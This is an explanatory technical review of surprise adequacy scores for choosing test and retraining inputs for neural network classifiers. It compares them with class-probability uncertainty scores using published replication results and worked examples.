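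DSA seems much more dependable, as it found more mistakes than random selection in all 22 classification settings. But some of its results are suspiciously good. On a set of Android apps from 2019, the network was right about 96% of the time, yet it misclassified every app that DSA selected. Because the only classes are malware and harmless, reversing the network's answers on those apps would correct all of them.

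The code could produce this result simply by comparing each input with the training traces of its true class instead of its predicted class. A misclassified input would then often lie among the traces of another class and get a very high score. This comparison would require labels that the tester is not supposed to need. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so someone can check this. Until someone does, the DSA figures are weak evidence that the score works equally well on every network.

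### Three ways to use fewer training traces

Storing fewer training traces makes LSA and DSA faster. Weiss and colleagues tested three ways to choose which ones to keep:

- Uniform sampling picks traces at random, so on average it preserves their distribution.
- Unsurprising-first sampling keeps the traces with the lowest LSA in each class, in order to leave out noise and outliers.
- Neighbour-free sampling removes near-duplicates. If two traces of the same predicted class are less than a small distance $\varepsilon$ apart, only one of them stays.

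Weiss and colleagues argue that removing near-duplicate traces increases the distance from any new input to its nearest trace by at most $\varepsilon$, and infer that DSA will also change only slightly. That is usually reasonable, but DSA also uses a second distance, measured from the nearest trace, and removing a duplicate can change which trace is nearest.

Suppose a layer has one neuron and a new input has its trace at 0. Class A has training traces at −1.00, −1.04 and 1.01, and class B has one at 3.01. The nearest A trace is −1.00, which is 4.01 away from class B, so DSA is 1.00/4.01 = 0.25. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the procedure may drop −1.00 as a near-duplicate of −1.04. The nearest A trace is then 1.01, which is only 2.00 away from class B, so DSA doubles to 0.51.

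Such cases seem to be rare or harmless on MNIST. With a third of the training data, uniform and neighbour-free sampling reduced DSA's detection of adversarial images by less than 1%, and unsurprising-first sampling reduced it by less than 2%. On corrupted images, uniform sampling did slightly better than the other two methods. It also requires the least computation, since unsurprising-first sampling needs an LSA value for every training input, and neighbour-free sampling needs trial and error to find the $\varepsilon$ that leaves the desired number of traces.

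LSA, for which they used only uniform sampling, lost slightly more but still worked well with half the data.

### Faster code

Weiss and colleagues also rewrote the original program to give the same scores in less time. The new version processes whole arrays at once, spreads the work over several processor cores, and runs each input through the network once instead of twice.

On a desktop computer, the time to compute DSA for 10,000 test digits fell from 132 seconds to 4, a 33-fold speedup. Array processing alone cut it to 25 seconds, and parallel processing cut it to 4. On a laptop, DSA became about 22 times faster. LSA gained much less, going from 10 seconds to 4 on the laptop and staying at 12 on the desktop. These times come from a single run and exclude preparation, such as recording the training traces. Kim and colleagues now direct users of their original code to the faster version.

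Surprise scores still take longer to compute than scores that use only the network's output. For the three classification datasets in the 2026 study, selecting 200 inputs in every setting took an average of 597 seconds per dataset with DSA, 291 seconds with LSA, and 52 seconds with DeepGini, which uses only the class probabilities.

### How much of the ranking survives

In 2023, Kim and colleagues recomputed all three scores with random samples of the training set and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full set. They repeated each experiment 20 times. The table gives the average rank correlation and computing time on CIFAR-10.

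| Training data used | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 (17 s) | 0.80 (42 s) | 0.98 (10 s) |
| 30% | 0.98 (36 s) | 0.86 (126 s) | 1.00 (14 s) |
| 50% | 0.99 (50 s) | 0.90 (218 s) | 1.00 (17 s) |
| 70% | 0.99 (65 s) | 0.94 (311 s) | 1.00 (21 s) |
| 100% | 1 (89 s) | 1 (432 s) | 1 (26 s) |

Sampling the training data saves the most time for DSA, but it also changes DSA's ranking the most. With a 10% sample, about nine in ten inputs lose their nearest training trace, so DSA has to use another one. MDSA depends only on the mean and covariance, which a sample can estimate well. MDSA also gains little from sampling on a dataset of this size, because it runs faster on all the training data than DSA does on a tenth of it.

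Kim and colleagues state that all the correlations are above 0.80, even with 10% of the data, but they report a correlation of 0.64 for MDSA on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, sampling saves hours. These are the results for the two scores they computed there:

| Training data used | LSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | failed | 0.75 (27 min) |
| 30% | 0.92 (84 min) | 0.96 (78 min) |
| 50% | 0.98 (137 min) | 0.99 (129 min) |
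| 70% | 0.99 (191 min) | 1.00 (180 min) |
| 100% | 1 (271 min) | 1 (255 min) |

MDSA is hardly faster than LSA here, because running the training images through the network takes about three hours for either score. This also explains why a 10% sample makes MDSA 9.5 times faster on ImageNet but only 2.5 times faster on CIFAR-10. A tester who saves the traces spends those three hours only once, but has to collect the traces again whenever the network is retrained.

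### A faithful copy of a poor ranking

A high rank correlation shows that sampling has preserved the ranking, which is useful only if the original ranking was good. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training data reproduces the full-data MDSA ranking with a correlation of 0.98. But even with the full training set and the same layer, MDSA detects Carlini–Wagner images no better than chance, with an AUC-ROC of 0.49.

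DSA's ranking changes noticeably with sampling, but Weiss and colleagues found that sampling barely reduces DSA's ability to detect altered digits. Ordinary images can swap places with each other in the ranking without affecting how well the score separates them from altered ones.

Rank correlation also gives equal weight to the whole list, while a tester who can label only a few images uses just the top. If the first 100 images in a ranking of 10,000 are swapped with those in places 5,001 to 5,100, the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.97, although the two top-100 lists have no images in common. For test selection, it would be more useful to report the share of the top 100 that stays in the top 100 after sampling, and how many of those images the network gets wrong.

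### What shared tools make repeatable

Several of these comparisons used to require separate research programs, but Weiss and Tonella's *DNN-TIP* library now includes LSA, DSA, MDSA and the clustered variants, along with neuron coverage measures and a standard measure of how early the mistakes appear in a ranking. Researchers can easily compute all the scores from the same saved traces, so differences between the scores cannot come from using a different network or layer.

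*ADEPT* covers LSA and DSA but not MDSA. Users set the layer and LSA's variance threshold in a configuration file. The program can reuse saved traces, and it reports preparation and scoring times separately. If the user doesn't name a layer, the program selects one automatically. Because LSA can vary a lot between layers, anyone who publishes results from the program should state which layer it selected. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds, which the program does not do for them.

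## Whether surprise adds anything to the model's own uncertainty

Networks make more mistakes on surprising inputs. Kim and colleagues found this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2018, and for house numbers, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in 2023. The pattern held whether they built up the test sets from the least or the most surprising image, and on this evidence they call surprise a reliable predictor of whether the network is right.

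Every classifier produces class probabilities along with its answer, and it makes more mistakes when those probabilities are spread out, so testers can already use them to find likely mistakes. Kim and colleagues describe surprise as technically one kind of uncertainty quantification, but their experiments do not compare it with the probabilities. Storing and searching training traces to measure surprise is worthwhile only if it reveals mistakes that the probabilities do not.

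### Why falling accuracy does not settle the question

A surprise score can predict mistakes well and still add nothing to the network's own confidence. Suppose a network is confident about 800 of 1,000 test images and unsure about the other 200, and it misclassifies 2% of the first group and 30% of the second. Suppose also that the 250 most surprising images consist of 100 confident cases and 150 unsure ones, and that within each group the error rate is the same for surprising images as for the rest. These 250 images then contain 2 + 45 = 47 mistakes, or 18.8%, and the remaining 750 contain 14 + 15 = 29, or 3.9%. The network misclassifies the surprising images almost five times as often, but a tester who already knew which images it was unsure about would learn nothing more about its mistakes from the surprise score.

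Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable because testers often compute surprise from the last hidden layer, and the network computes its class probabilities from the same activations. The earlier example has a layer with one neuron and two equally common classes, whose activations have means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1. The table shows four inputs for this example that the network puts in the class with mean 2.

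| Activation | MDSA | One minus the highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.0000003 |

Surprise and uncertainty both rise as the activation moves from 2.0 towards the other class. The input at 3.8 is as surprising as the one at 0.2, but it lies on the side of its class away from the other class, and the network's output is almost certain.

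If new inputs followed the two bell curves, that certainty would be justified. One minus the highest probability would be the exact chance of a mistake, and no surprise score could improve on it. Surprise can help only where the probabilities are wrong, which is most likely for inputs unlike the training data. Its usefulness therefore depends on how often the network misclassifies inputs like the one at 3.8.

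### Scores from the class probabilities

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Four common scores turn this vector into a single measure of uncertainty:

- One minus the highest probability, sometimes called vanilla softmax, is 0.30.
- Entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.
- DeepGini, $1-\sum_c p_c^2$, is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. This is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the vector differ.
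- The prediction-confidence score uses the gap between the top two classes. Subtracted from one, so that higher means less certain, it is 1 − (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.50.

The DeepGini paper proves that the score has a single maximum, where all classes are equally likely. Weiss and Tonella point out that uncertainty measured from the highest probability has the same property, so it does not favour DeepGini. Entropy has it too. The paper justifies choosing DeepGini over entropy on the grounds that it is simpler and needs no information theory, but reports no experiment comparing the two.

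The four scores can rank inputs differently. The vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) tie on highest probability. The second is more uncertain by DeepGini and entropy, but the first is more uncertain by the gap between the top two classes. With only two classes, all four scores depend on the higher probability alone, so they give the same order.

These uncertainty measures all need a classifier that outputs probabilities, as *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) notes for entropy. A steering network that outputs a single angle gives no probabilities, so its output provides no ready-made uncertainty score to use instead of surprise. LSA and MDSA still work on such a network.

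### The replication with 32,200 models

The paper that introduced DeepGini claimed that the method finds mistakes better than neuron coverage and surprise coverage do. To check this, Weiss and Tonella wrote their own code without consulting the original. They used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDB film reviews. Each dataset had an ordinary test set and a second set twice as large, which added corrupted inputs such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors.

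The comparison covered 39 ways of ordering tests, of which 24 used neuron coverage and 10 used surprise. The surprise methods were DSA, LSA, MDSA and the two multimodal variants, each applied once as a raw score and once through surprise coverage. The remaining five methods were DeepGini, the three other scores above, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 200 times with random neurons switched off and records how often the predicted class changes.

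Weiss and Tonella trained 100 networks for each of four tasks, which accounts for 400 of the 32,200 models. The other 31,800 match the number of retrained copies needed to try every method and random choice on both test sets of each task.

The original DeepGini experiments used adversarial examples as the difficult inputs. Weiss and Tonella's replication used corrupted inputs instead, because most attacks change an image only until a wrong class overtakes the right one. This leaves the top probabilities close together, which is what DeepGini measures. With the change, DeepGini's score fell from above 98% on adversarial digits to 87.8% on corrupted digits.

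These percentages are the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), a standard measure in test prioritization. If $n$ inputs include $m$ mistakes, and $o_i$ is the position of the $i$-th mistake in the ordering, then

$$\mathrm{APFD}=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} o_i}{n\,m}+\frac{1}{2n}$$

For ten inputs with mistakes in first and fourth place, the score is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 80%. A perfect order would score 90%, because two mistakes cannot both come first. The table gives the averages over 100 networks, first for the ordinary test set and then for corrupted inputs.

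| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
| LSA | 87.5 / 65.1 | 61.0 / 64.3 | 49.8 / 47.3 | 55.8 / 56.1 |
| MDSA | 89.9 / 68.6 | 64.3 / 64.3 | 56.1 / 53.0 | 65.8 / 64.1 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Highest class probability | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
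| Entropy | 98.2 / 87.3 | 86.0 / 72.5 | 71.0 / 69.0 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.4 / 90.6 | 83.7 / 73.1 | – | 60.4 / 56.6 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 51.3 / 70.4 | 49.7 / 59.6 | 50.3 / 49.9 | 51.3 / 50.0 |

DeepGini beats all three surprise scores on all eight test sets, which confirms the original claim and extends it to raw surprise. But the highest class probability does just as well, so DeepGini's formula adds almost nothing. The identical results on film reviews are not further evidence of this, because the two measures always rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes.

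DSA is the best of the surprise scores throughout. LSA does slightly worse than a random order on CIFAR-10. Neuron coverage mostly stays near the 50% expected of a random order, with some odd exceptions. For example, plain neuron coverage got only 26.5% on the ordinary film reviews. Reversing its order would have given 73.5%, level with DeepGini, but a tester without labels could not have known to do that.

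APFD understates the gap on CIFAR-10. Those networks misclassify about 31% of ordinary test images, so even a perfect order would score only about 85%. If $p$ is the share of test inputs misclassified, AUC-ROC equals $(\mathrm{APFD}-p/2)/(1-p)$. Using the error rates from the same study, DSA's AUC-ROC is roughly 0.93, 0.80, 0.66 and 0.69 on the four ordinary test sets, in the order of the table, and DeepGini's is 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.78.

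Weiss and Tonella also tested whether these differences could be due to chance in training. They compared every pair of methods across the 100 networks with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method consistently beats the other when both use the same network. The 39 methods form 741 pairs, some of which would look different by luck, so they multiplied every p-value by 741. After this correction, the scores from class probabilities still beat surprise and neuron coverage, with very low p-values and large effects. DeepGini, entropy and the highest probability did not differ significantly from one another.

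### Selecting data for retraining, and the cost

A tester can also use such an ordering to choose which new inputs to label and add to the training data, which is called active learning. Weiss and Tonella split each test set in two, used each method to select inputs from one half for retraining, and measured accuracy on the other half. The table shows the gain in accuracy over a random selection of the same size, in percentage points, for the sets with corrupted inputs.

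| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| LSA | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| MDSA | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| DeepGini | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Highest class probability | 0.90 | 1.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Here DSA performs about as well as the uncertainty scores, and the significance tests found no difference between them. On film reviews, DSA and MDSA did better than DeepGini. The gains are small for every method. On corrupted digits, retraining on randomly chosen inputs already raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5%, and choosing them by DSA added another 0.8 points. With the ordinary test sets, none of these five scores gained as much as 0.3 points.

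Surprise should do relatively better at this task, because a network can learn from an unfamiliar input once someone has labelled it. A label for an ambiguous input is less useful, since more data of the same kind cannot resolve the ambiguity.

Running time is a good reason to avoid DSA, which is far slower than scores based on class probabilities. It is a weak reason to reject MDSA, whose gap with those scores is smaller. MDSA took about two minutes to order a CIFAR-10 test set, compared with three seconds for DeepGini. On film reviews, both took three seconds. On digits, MDSA took 60 seconds and Monte Carlo dropout took 221. *MetaSel* reports a smaller difference on CIFAR-10, with 3.0 seconds for MDSA and 2.1 for DeepGini.

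### Unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous ones

The two kinds of score should differ most when the network is unsure about a familiar input or confident about a novel one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) illustrate the distinction with handwritten digits. One image could be either a 1 or a 4, and nobody can tell which the writer meant. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the input, so training cannot remove it. Another image shows a 4 written as the Roman numeral IV. A person can read it easily, but a network trained only on Arabic numerals has no basis for a correct answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model and would be reduced by better training data.

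Class probabilities should reveal an input that could be either a 1 or a 4, since a well-trained network will divide its probability between the two. They may not reveal an adversarial input. In an example from *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, an image that still looks like an ostrich can be classified as a panda with 99% confidence. A tester who orders images from most to least uncertain would put it near the bottom of the list.

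Class probabilities detect unfamiliar inputs better than this argument suggests. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports detection scores from 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures. With only a few dimensions, the softmax becomes more confident far from the training data, as at 3.8 in the one-neuron example. But a small network trained on three kinds of digit reliably mapped pictures of clothing to the region of low confidence.

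One explanation in that paper is that deep networks filter for features relevant to their task. A picture of a shirt contains few of the strokes that a digit network responds to, so it may activate the network only weakly. Weak activations make the class probabilities more even. If a familiar image gives two classes raw scores of 4 and 0, the higher probability is 0.98. Halving all the activations of the last hidden layer (and ignoring constant terms) gives scores of 2 and 0, and the higher probability falls to 0.88. The explanation fits Müller and Hein's finding that many foreign images produce short traces.

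### A test with ambiguous images

Ordinary test sets contain too few ambiguous images to show how the scores behave on them. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 MNIST test digits whose class probabilities had the highest entropy and judged only 18 of them possibly ambiguous. Some of the others barely looked like digits, and some were clear digits for which the network's predictions still had high entropy.

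AmbiGuess generates ambiguous images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It searches for sets of numbers that decode to a mixture of two classes, such as an 8 that could also pass for a 3. A classifier's first guess on these images is right about half the time, and one of its first two guesses is almost always right.

They then measured how well 16 scores separate ordinary test images from four kinds of difficult ones. "Invalid" images are pictures of clothing given to a digit classifier, or pictures of digits given to a clothing classifier. The table gives AUC-ROC values, averaged over four network designs with five training runs each.

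| Score and dataset | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, MNIST | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| DSA, MNIST | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LSA, MNIST | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| MDSA, MNIST | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Highest class probability, Fashion-MNIST | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DSA, Fashion-MNIST | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
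| LSA, Fashion-MNIST | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| MDSA, Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

DSA and MDSA are clearly better than the class probabilities at detecting adversarial, corrupted and invalid images, but far worse at detecting ambiguous ones. This is good evidence that the two kinds of score measure different things, which is why Weiss and colleagues recommend using several scores together.

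The results in the adversarial column depend heavily on the attack. If an attack stops as soon as the model predicts the wrong class, the probabilities stay close together, and scores based on the output can detect the adversarial example. A stronger attack can push the wrong class's probability close to 100%, which makes those scores useless. Adversarial examples could therefore favour DeepGini in one experiment and surprise in another.

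LSA got only 0.17 on ambiguous digits, which means that it rated the ordinary digit as more surprising than the ambiguous one 83% of the time. Weiss and colleagues take the very low values for ambiguous images as confirmation that surprise detects only unfamiliar inputs, but a score that ignored ambiguity would get 0.5. The training data probably caused the lower values. Weiss and colleagues added images from the same generator to the training set so that the ambiguous test images would be familiar. If generated images resemble one another more than images of real handwriting do, their traces lie in a dense cluster and LSA will be low.

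If the training data contained no ambiguous digits, an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 might well produce a trace far from both groups. Both scores would then be high, as they are at 0.2 in the one-neuron example. The experiment shows that an ambiguous input need not be surprising, but the very low figures may not hold for a network trained on ordinary data.

### The same corrupted digits with opposite results

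In the experiment with ambiguous images, DSA scores higher on corrupted digits than the highest class probability, at 0.87 against 0.78. In the replication study, which used corrupted digits from the same collection, the highest class probability scores higher, at 88.1% against 69.7% for DSA. These results can both be right because the positive cases are corrupted images in the first experiment and misclassified images in the second.

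In the replication study, the networks correctly classified 99.2% of the ordinary digits and 93.7% of the combined set, half of which was corrupted. They must therefore have classified about 88% of the corrupted digits correctly. A tester who labels corrupted digits first will spend most of the labelling budget on images that the network already classifies correctly.

A score that only detected corruption, placing every corrupted digit before every ordinary one but ordering each group at random, would reach an APFD of about 72%. DSA's 69.7% is close to that.

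The clothing images support this reading. By the same calculation, the model classifies only about 54% of the corrupted ones correctly, so finding corrupted images is much closer to finding mistakes. DSA scores almost as high as DeepGini on that set, at 71.5% against 72.4%.

### Whether novelty is the right target

A defender of surprise can reply that it was never meant to find mistakes. In 2023, Kim and colleagues wrote that surprise is best at capturing the "out-of-boundness" of a new input, meaning how far it lies outside the training data. In *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers, Hu, Guo and colleagues also separate finding mistakes from detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They leave out work that only does the latter, because the network may classify such inputs correctly.

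The reply is fair for some uses. A driving system that hands over to a person when the scene is unfamiliar needs a novelty score, even if the network would have handled many of those scenes. The reply is less convincing for test prioritization, since Kim and colleagues present surprise as a predictor of correctness in the same article. The scores that take less compute do better on that task.

The distance between traces has limits even as a measure of novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that having unusual activations is not the same as coming from a different distribution. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs, the dogs' activations were so similar to the cats' that detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis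 distance gave an AUC-ROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

A classifier with no "dog" class gets every dog wrong, and its class probabilities offer little help in detecting these errors because they are computed from the same activations as the surprise score. If the last hidden layer does not separate cats from dogs, no score computed from that layer or from the output can separate them. An earlier layer might, though Li and colleagues concentrate on the last one.

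Uncertainty also fails as a novelty detector because the network can be uncertain about familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and the network divides its probability among them even though such photographs are ordinary in the dataset. Scores based on the output separated these photographs from images outside the dataset with an AUC-ROC of only about 0.6. This is less of a problem for a tester looking for mistakes, because the network is more likely to disagree with the label when a photograph shows, for example, a desk with a laptop, a mouse and a cup.

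Li and colleagues also combined the two kinds of score by putting the Mahalanobis distance and the highest class probability on the same scale and adding them. For some networks, the sum detected photographs of textures better than either score alone. It had no clear advantage on plant and animal photographs or on a set of foreign images chosen to resemble ImageNet. They were detecting foreign images, however, and the sum might perform differently at predicting mistakes.

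### Surprise on fine-tuned models

*MetaSel*, a newer paper, compares eleven methods, including DSA, LSA and MDSA, for picking small sets of unlabelled images to test a model. It compares them in a setting where novelty should matter, using classifiers trained on clean images and then trained further on a small sample of corrupted ones, as a company might adapt a general model to a new camera. The comparison covers 68 combinations of dataset, corruption and severity.

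*MetaSel* scores each method by dividing the number of mistakes it finds by the most it could have found within the labeling budget. If the test set contains more than 100 mistakes and labeling 100 images reveals 61 of them, the score is 0.61. *MetaSel*'s own method found the most mistakes in almost every case and tied for the lead in the rest. It has an advantage over the others because it also uses the original model and looks for images on which the two models disagree.

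The second-place results are more informative about surprise. For medium corruption, there were 92 combinations of model and budget, with budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the test set.

| Best method after *MetaSel*'s own | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Meta-model (uncertainty plus disagreement among several networks) | 43 |
| DATIS (labels of nearby training images) | 27 |
| NNS (probabilities averaged over nearby test images) | 15 |
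| DeepGini, highest probability or top-two gap | 6 |
| TestRank (raw class scores plus neighbours) | 1 |
| DSA, LSA or MDSA | 0 |

No surprise score came second, but the simple uncertainty scores rarely did either. *MetaSel* confirms that DSA is the best of the three surprise scores, and its own method outperformed all three on every model. The paper describes ranking inputs in ascending order of surprise while giving priority to the more surprising ones, which is contradictory. This is probably a wording error, but if the code did sort in ascending order, the comparison would be unfair to the surprise scores.

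DATIS starts from nearly the same information as DSA. It finds the training traces nearest to the new one and gives each a weight of $\exp(-d^2/\tau)$, where $d$ is its distance from the new trace and $\tau$ is a setting. It then adds up the weights for each true label. The score is the largest total for any other class divided by the total for the predicted class. Suppose the network predicts the digit 7, $\tau=1$, and there are three nearest traces: two from images of a 7, at squared distances of 1 and 2, and one from an image of a 1, at a squared distance of 1. The totals are 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503 for the 7 and 0.368 for the 1, which gives a score of 0.73.

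This score measures whether the training data around the input support the network's answer. It does not measure novelty, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves it unchanged. DATIS came second 27 times without using the output probabilities, so activation traces do contain useful information about mistakes, but the surprise scores may be a poor way of extracting it.

### Comparing inputs at equal confidence

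None of these contests between single scores can show whether surprise adds something. DSA could lose to DeepGini on every dataset and still improve it, if the two scores miss different mistakes. The direct test is to predict mistakes from both at once. With $u$ for an uncertainty score and $s$ for a surprise score, a suitable model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mistake})}{1-P(\text{mistake})}=f(u)+\beta s$$

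where $f$ is a flexible curve fitted to labelled data. If $\beta$ is clearly above zero, surprising inputs fail more often than unsurprising ones about which the network is equally confident. The curve has to be flexible because networks are often overconfident. With a straight line in its place, surprise could appear to help merely by making up for the poor fit.

In a simpler version that needs no model, the tester sorts the inputs by their highest class probability, divides the list into groups of nearly equal confidence, and compares the error rates of the more and less surprising halves of each group. In the example of 1,000 images, both halves would have an error rate of 2% for the high-confidence images and 30% for the low-confidence ones, so the apparent fivefold difference would disappear.

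Researchers should choose the layer before seeing the results and repeat the test over several trained networks. They should also report results separately for ordinary, corrupted and foreign inputs. Surprise can help most where class probabilities are least reliable, so it could easily add nothing on ordinary test images but a good deal on corrupted ones, and pooled results would hide this difference. Finally, researchers should order new inputs by the combined prediction and count how many more mistakes the first few hundred contain, because a statistically significant difference may not reduce the labelling needed.

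Several published methods come close to combining surprise with the model's own uncertainty. NIRVANA, which Weiss and Tonella describe in their paper on uncertainty, trains a classifier to predict mistakes, but from several uncertainty scores. TestRank combines raw class scores with information about neighbouring inputs. *MetaSel* reports that each of its method's inputs contributed when they were removed one at a time, including an out-of-distribution score called ODIN. This is the nearest thing to a positive result, but ODIN rescales the network's output and slightly alters the image rather than measuring a distance between traces.

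None of these experiments isolates what LSA, DSA or MDSA adds among inputs on which the model is equally confident, nor does the 2022 replication or the 2023 article by Kim and colleagues. But Weiss and Tonella released trained models and calculated priorities for all four tasks with their replication, so anyone could run this comparison without training new networks.

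## Choosing inputs for retraining by their surprise

Testers who find inputs that a network handles badly can label some of them and train the network further. In 2018, Kim and colleagues claimed that choosing these inputs by surprise improves accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a literature review done with the company Axis Communications, advised practitioners to make networks more accurate by retraining them on inputs sampled systematically by surprise. In 2023, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on more networks and retreated from their 2018 claim.

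### The 2018 experiment

For each attack, the procedure was as follows:

1. Compute the surprise score of every attacked image.
2. Take the range from 0 to the upper limit set by hand, and mark off its lowest quarter, lowest half, lowest three quarters and the whole range.
3. Draw 100 images at random from one of these ranges, and train the existing network on them for five more epochs (passes through the images).
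4. Measure accuracy on all the images from that attack.

Kim and colleagues did this 20 times for each range and averaged the results. The quarters are equal divisions of the score, so they can hold different numbers of images. With DSA's upper limit of 2, for example, the lowest quarter holds every image that scores up to 0.5.

Two scores, two image classifiers and five attacks make 20 configurations. The steering network Dave-2 adds three more, using LSA and road images with altered lighting or black rectangles. A wider range of surprise was expected to give a more varied sample and therefore better retraining. The full range gave the best results in 13 of the 23 configurations, compared with about six expected by chance, but in none of the three for Dave-2.

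### Where the 77.5% comes from

The headline figure comes from one configuration, the digit classifier under the FGSM attack with images chosen by DSA. The table gives accuracy on attacked digits for that configuration, for LSA on the same attack, and for both DSA and LSA in the 2023 rerun.

| Images drawn from | DSA, 2018 | LSA, 2018 | DSA, 2023 | LSA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 11.65% | 11.65% | 12.29% | 12.29% |
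| Lowest quarter | 15.60% | 25.81% | 24.57% | 23.37% |
| Lowest half | 19.67% | 28.45% | 28.03% | 26.83% |
| Lowest three quarters | 26.37% | 29.66% | 27.67% | 28.45% |
| Full range | 27.69% | 23.70% | 28.86% | 26.87% |

The increase in accuracy from 15.60% to 27.69% is 12 percentage points, or 77.5% in relative terms. The retrained network still misclassified 72% of the attacked digits. (The running text of the 2018 paper misprints the second figure as 28.69%, which would make the relative gain 84%.) For the same network and attack, sampling from the full range of LSA gave the lowest accuracy.

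The bigger problem is that the full range is compared with the least surprising images, and nobody would choose to retrain on only those. A tester without a surprise score would pick at random, which is nearly the same as drawing from the full range, since that range leaves out only the images above the upper limit. So the 77.5% mostly measures how much worse a tester does by using only the least surprising images than by ignoring surprise.

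If drawing images from the full range is close to drawing them at random, it should give similar accuracy with LSA and DSA for the same network and attack, unless one of the upper limits excludes many images. But in the 2018 results for the Carlini–Wagner attack on digits, the full range gave 92.6% accuracy with LSA and 13.6% with DSA. In the rerun, the figures were 15.2% and 15.6%. Something other than surprise, perhaps a different batch of attacked images or different training settings, probably caused the gap in 2018.

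The final test set of 10,000 attacked images included the 100 used for retraining. Memorizing those 100 could add at most one percentage point to accuracy, which is too little to explain the FGSM result. But it could explain the entire gain for the BIM-B attack on CIFAR-10, where retraining raised accuracy from 0% to at most 0.9%, or about 90 images. Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy only on altered images, so they would have missed any loss of accuracy on ordinary ones.

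### The rerun in 2023

The 2023 article extended the retraining experiment to MDSA and to two more image datasets, one of house numbers and the other CIFAR-100. In the headline configuration, retraining on the lowest quarter now gave 24.57% and retraining on the full range gave 28.86%, a relative gain of about 17%. The full-range result had barely changed since 2018, while the lowest-quarter result had risen by 9 points. Most of the original 77.5% gain therefore came from a poor lowest-quarter result in 2018 that did not recur.

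Kim and colleagues report that the full range was best in 39 of 66 configurations. Their tables contain only 63, because they did not run the JSMA attack on CIFAR-100, and the full range is best in 36 of those. They seem to have counted the three missing configurations as wins for the full range. Leaving these out hardly changes the proportion, but the differences are small. Across the 57 image-classification configurations, the full range beats the lowest quarter by a median of 0.6 percentage points.

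Some differences are larger, and they go in both directions. Against Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10, the full range beat the lowest quarter by 9 to 12 points with all three scores, and LSA had shown a similar gap in 2018. This looks like a real effect, though the lowest half already gives most of the gain. Against BIM-B on digits, wider ranges did worse. Accuracy fell from 21.4% with the lowest quarter to 14.9% with the full range for LSA, and from 21.8% to 14.7% for MDSA.

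The choice of images often hardly mattered. Retraining on 100 BIM-A digits raised accuracy from 0.9% to about 96%, whichever surprise range they came from. On CIFAR-100, retraining improved on the original network for only one of the four attacks, Carlini–Wagner, where accuracy rose from 0% to between 27% and 29%. No score or range produced a gain against the other three attacks, and against BIM-A retraining lowered accuracy from 44.4% to between 39.4% and 41.3%.

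Kim and colleagues found no consistent pattern across ranges, attacks and scores, and now "caution against only using SA to guide retraining".

### Is novelty necessary, or sufficient?

Their explanation is that a high surprise score is necessary but not sufficient for an input to be useful in retraining. A high score suggests that the input was not in the training data, but other inputs may matter more.

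An input can have a high surprise score and still add little to retraining. It may be irrelevant to the task, like a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs, or it may closely resemble other high-scoring inputs. Suppose a car's camera records 100 nearly identical frames of an overturned lorry. All 100 may score very high, because the score compares each frame with the training data and not with the other frames. Once someone has labelled the first few, the rest add little. A tester could reduce this problem by retraining after each small batch and computing the scores again, but this would require recording all the training traces again each time.

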